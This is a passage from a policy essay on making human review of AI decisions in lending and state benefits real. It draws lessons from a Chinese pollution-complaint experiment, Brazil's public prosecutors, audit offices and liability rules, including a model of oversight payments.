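The private and public complaints had much the same wording. Private complaints reduced violations by about 24%, and public ones by about 62%, compared with plants that got no complaints. Public complaints also reduced the average sulphur dioxide concentration in plants' emissions by 12%. Nearly all the improvement came from plants that had broken the limits in the weeks before the experiment. Most plants already owned the equipment they needed and had been switching it off to save energy.

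To test whether publicity itself made the difference, the researchers then hired a promotion company to add about ten "likes" and "shares" to half of the public posts, which otherwise averaged fewer than one. Regulators became 40% more likely to reply to the promoted posts and nearly 65% more likely to investigate on site. Buntaine and colleagues conclude that public complaints shifted regulators' attention from economic growth towards avoiding unrest.

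Regulators acted on the complaints without new information about the violations or extra inspectors, so some of what looked like a staff shortage was a lack of incentive to act. To check whether regulators had taken the time from other plants, the researchers complained about a larger share of plants in some cities than in others. In the cities with more complaints, plants that got none did not pollute more, and sulphur dioxide in the air was about 3.5% lower, although the statistical evidence for that last figure is weak.

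The volunteers could do this only because the government published the readings, and the work took skill. Twelve graduate students checked the data and found that more than half of the apparent violations were false alarms, caused, for example, by a plant shutting down. Other citizens filed about 272,000 pollution complaints in the same months, but only 2% concerned violations by these plants. Most of the complaints described bad smells or dirty water near people's homes.

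If the result carries over to AI, an authority should publish figures on each large lender's oversight, such as the share of planted errors its officers catch and the number of files each officer handles per day. A consumer group could then post the worst scores on social media and tag the regulator. This inference depends on officials fearing public anger more than they fear the banks. Pollution that affects a whole city may worry them more than loans wrongly refused to people who don't know each other. Regulators who respond to ten purchased "likes" are also easy to manipulate, because a bank's competitor can buy likes as cheaply as a researcher can.

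### Brazil's prosecutors

Brazil's public prosecutors, the Ministério Público, are a watchdog with far more power than a volunteer on Weibo. They bring civil lawsuits on behalf of the public as well as criminal charges. A 1985 law created the "public civil action" for harm to shared interests such as clean air, and the 1988 constitution made the prosecutors independent of the government. *Revisiting a "Promising Institution"* (McAllister, 2008) describes how they use these powers.

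Prosecutors can open an investigation after a complaint or on their own initiative, and can demand documents from companies and public bodies. They then drop the case, sue, or negotiate a written agreement that a court can enforce. By one estimate, they settled 90–95% of consumer cases. Campaign groups and government agencies can also file public civil actions, but prosecutors file more than 90% of them, partly because the groups and agencies often prefer to take a complaint to prosecutors. *Better Representing the "Diffuse and Collective Interests"* puts the prosecutors' share of environmental cases at almost 96%, whereas private citizens and groups file most environmental suits in the United States.

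One of the earliest cases sought US$800 million from 24 petrochemical and steel companies in the industrial district of Cubatão to stabilise hillsides and clean up soil and rivers. By November 2001, São Paulo state prosecutors alone had 9,203 open environmental investigations and lawsuits.

A count of cases doesn't show how much cleaner the rivers became, so this evidence is weaker than the Chinese experiment's. In a later book, McAllister nonetheless judged the approach "in many ways a success story", a passage Crawford (2009) quotes with approval in *A Response to Professor McAllister's Reply*.

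Results varied widely within Brazil. In São Paulo, prosecutors clashed with the state's environmental agency, set few priorities and waited years for judgments. In Pará, in the Amazon, state prosecutors depended too much on the state government, while a few federal prosecutors achieved more. Criminal cases have fared badly. Mongabay's *The rise of anti-corruption prosecutors in the Amazon region* (2025) reports that a federal anti-corruption chamber has dismissed about 90% of the criminal complaints it has reviewed over more than twenty years, most often for lack of evidence. Luciano Loubet, a Brazilian prosecutor, told Samarthya-Howard (2025) that civil cases are easier because a criminal charge requires proof of intent or guilt.

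Other countries can't copy this cheaply. The number of prosecutors in São Paulo state almost doubled to 1,620, and the state paid them well enough to attract thousands of applicants for a few dozen places a year. A government that won't pay for twelve AI inspectors is unlikely to build such a body for AI. Brazil could use its existing prosecutors, and any country whose prosecutors or ombudsman already have similar powers could do the same.

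The settlement agreements would suit human oversight well. A bank could promise to limit each officer to 30 files a day and to pass a seeded-error test within six months, and a prosecutor could enforce those terms without arguing about what "effective" means. But prosecutors also depend on someone noticing the problem, and journalists can't report nominal oversight if they can't see it. One prosecutor in São Paulo estimated that 80% of his environmental investigations began with something he had read in a newspaper.

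### What a watchdog would need

A watchdog on AI oversight needs several things that a campaigner against a smoky factory can often do without. When a bank uses AI to assess loan applications, applicants need to know that it did, and those refused need an explanation and a way to have a person review the decision. Journalists and campaign groups need records that cover more than one applicant. Somebody needs legal standing, the right to bring the case to court. Loan officers who speak up need protection from losing their jobs.

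Vietnam's AI law defines an "affected person" as anyone whose rights, property, reputation or access to services are directly or indirectly affected by an AI system (translation published by ComplianceHub.Wiki, 2025). A refused applicant qualifies, but the law gives her few ways to act.

Brazil has another relevant proposal besides bill 2338/2023. On 23 June 2026 a committee of the Chamber of Deputies approved a bill on consumers' rights, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026).

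| What a watchdog needs | Vietnam's AI law | Brazil's bills |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that AI was used | No clear duty on a bank to tell loan applicants | The consumer bill requires clear notice to people who interact with AI |
| An explanation | On request, if there are signs of a violation or an effect on rights | The consumer bill lets people ask for the criteria, within the limits of trade secrecy |
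| Human review | No clear way to request it | Both bills include it |
| Records | Logs go to the authorities, which publish their findings and sanctions | The consumer bill provides for audits against discrimination |
| Legal standing | Applicants can claim for their own losses | Prosecutors and others can already sue for a group under existing law |

Brazil comes out well ahead, but its consumer bill grants rights to an explanation and a review only where a decision is automated. If a bank officer clicks "confirm", the bank could argue that a person made the decision, and the applicant would lose the right to human review even though the officer barely reviewed the case. The duty to announce AI could also fail, since an applicant who talks only to a loan officer may not count as having interacted with AI. Bill 2338/2023 avoids the first problem by giving the right of review to people affected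 by a high-risk system. Both bills could close the gap by covering any decision that relies substantially on an AI output.

A right to human review can become a formality, but requiring the bank to publish how often reviews reverse its decisions would help outsiders spot this. If 2,000 applicants a year ask for a review and the bank reverses three refusals, either its first decisions are very accurate or the reviews are a formality, and a journalist would have good reason to investigate.

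None of these rights protects the loan officer. In both countries, she would probably have to rely on general employment or whistleblower law, and she would be revealing customers' files and her employer's methods. An AI law could exempt reports of review times or daily targets from confidentiality duties when they are made to the regulator, a prosecutor or a union. She could then report the most useful facts without disclosing anyone's payslips.

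### When the state runs the system

Vietnam's law counts state agencies among the deployers. When a government uses AI to decide who gets a benefit, a family it refuses has no other welfare ministry to apply to, whereas a refused borrower can try another bank. Where one ministry both promotes and polices AI, as in Vietnam, exposing nominal oversight in a flagship project would also embarrass the people who paid for it.

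Outsiders matter most in these cases. Brazil's prosecutors have often sued the state. In a study cited by McAllister, 111 of 135 lawsuits over children's rights in São Paulo named a government agency as defendant. Most of the housing lawsuits accused city governments of failing to apply their own laws. Prosecutors could use the same argument against an AI regulator that never inspects a ministry.

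In a public civil action, a court can also order a ministry to take or stop a particular action, which is more useful than fining it. The judge can issue the order provisionally while the case continues. For example, a judge could order a welfare ministry to stop refusing benefits on the basis of a risk score until its caseworkers pass a seeded-error test. But judges know little about such tests, and an order that arrives after five years of appeals won't help a family that has already lost its home.

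An auditor-general, the official who checks government spending and performance, already has access to ministries' files. Audit offices can also check the regulator. New York's Comptroller found 17 potential violations where the city's department had found one. But audit offices usually can't force anyone to act. India's auditor had reported the missed drug inspections in Tamil Nadu a year before the Coldrif deaths.

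A legislature could strengthen this at little cost by having the audit office test a few ministries' AI systems each year, publish the results and set a deadline for each ministry to reply. The audit office would need the power to publish without the ministry's permission. Otherwise its report could go unpublished, like the audit of the system that scored 3.9 million children.

The state can take away an official watchdog's powers. McAllister notes that Brazilian politicians responded to the prosecutors' success by proposing to limit what the prosecutors could investigate. Critics also accused the prosecutors of favouring middle-class causes, such as a clean environment, over land reform and racial equality. Before the prosecutors began this work, the legal scholar David Trubek worried that a state body would crowd out private campaigners while avoiding the most important fights. A country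 should therefore let both prosecutors and campaign groups bring cases.

### Suing for damages

Civil liability could partly substitute for a regulator. If a bank has to compensate everyone it wrongly refuses, it has a reason to catch errors even if no inspector visits.

The size of that incentive depends on how many victims sue. The bank whose officers catch 20% of the software's 1,000 wrong refusals misses 800. Suppose real review would prevent 600 of those and cost US$60,000 a year, and each wrong refusal costs the applicant US$400. If 1% of victims sue and win, real review would save the bank only US$2,400 a year in compensation. If a prosecutor or consumer group could sue for all the victims at once, with a 30% chance of winning, real review would save US$72,000 a year on average, which is more than it costs. These figures are invented, but individual lawsuits work worst when small losses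 are spread over many people.

Bauer's *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* offers a formal model of liability for human oversight. Bauer founded and runs a compliance firm and discloses this interest. In the model, a provider can prove that it keeps capable people behind its AI only by promising to pay if the work fails. Let *v* be the client's loss and *θ* the chance that the client can establish the failure. To make the client whole on average, the promised payment must be at least

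*v* / *θ*

If clients can prove only one failure in four, the payment has to be four times the loss. The provider must also be able to afford that payment, and a court must be willing to enforce it. If a court limits payments to the actual loss, the promised payment is too small whenever proof is less than certain. Failures are even harder to prove if the client checks the work with an AI built on the same model as the provider's, since both AIs may make the same mistake.

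Bauer then argues that the law can get stuck enforcing only small payments. Courts may enforce larger ones only if they see that the promises protect something real, such as a provider's ability to take over when the AI fails. But the promises don't work when the enforceable payments are small, so judges see nothing to protect. A computer has checked that the conclusions in part of the mathematics follow from the assumptions, but this doesn't show that courts behave this way. Bauer chose the model's main values by calibration rather than estimating them from data, and knows of no court that has recognised this kind of interest.

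The model also concerns clients who negotiate a contract. A bank buying loan software could demand such a promise from the provider, but a loan applicant can't demand one from the bank. The model's point about proof is still useful in her case. If victims prove only one wrong refusal in a hundred, compensation would have to be a hundred times the loss to give the bank the full incentive.

Lawmakers can improve a claimant's odds by making the bank produce its records, or by presuming it was at fault unless it shows otherwise. The European Commission had planned a directive on such evidence problems in AI cases but dropped it from its work programme in February 2025. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, includes duties to disclose evidence and some presumptions in the victim's favour. But it mainly covers injury and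 damage to property or data, so it won't help someone who was refused a loan.

Under Vietnam's compensation rule for high-risk systems, a loan applicant doesn't have to prove fault, but she still has to show that the system harmed her. Extending the rule to any system that scores loan applicants would stop banks from avoiding it by having a credit officer click to approve the decision, and would need no extra inspectors. But the applicant's lawyer would need the bank's log to find out what the software recommended, so the regulator has to make banks keep one.
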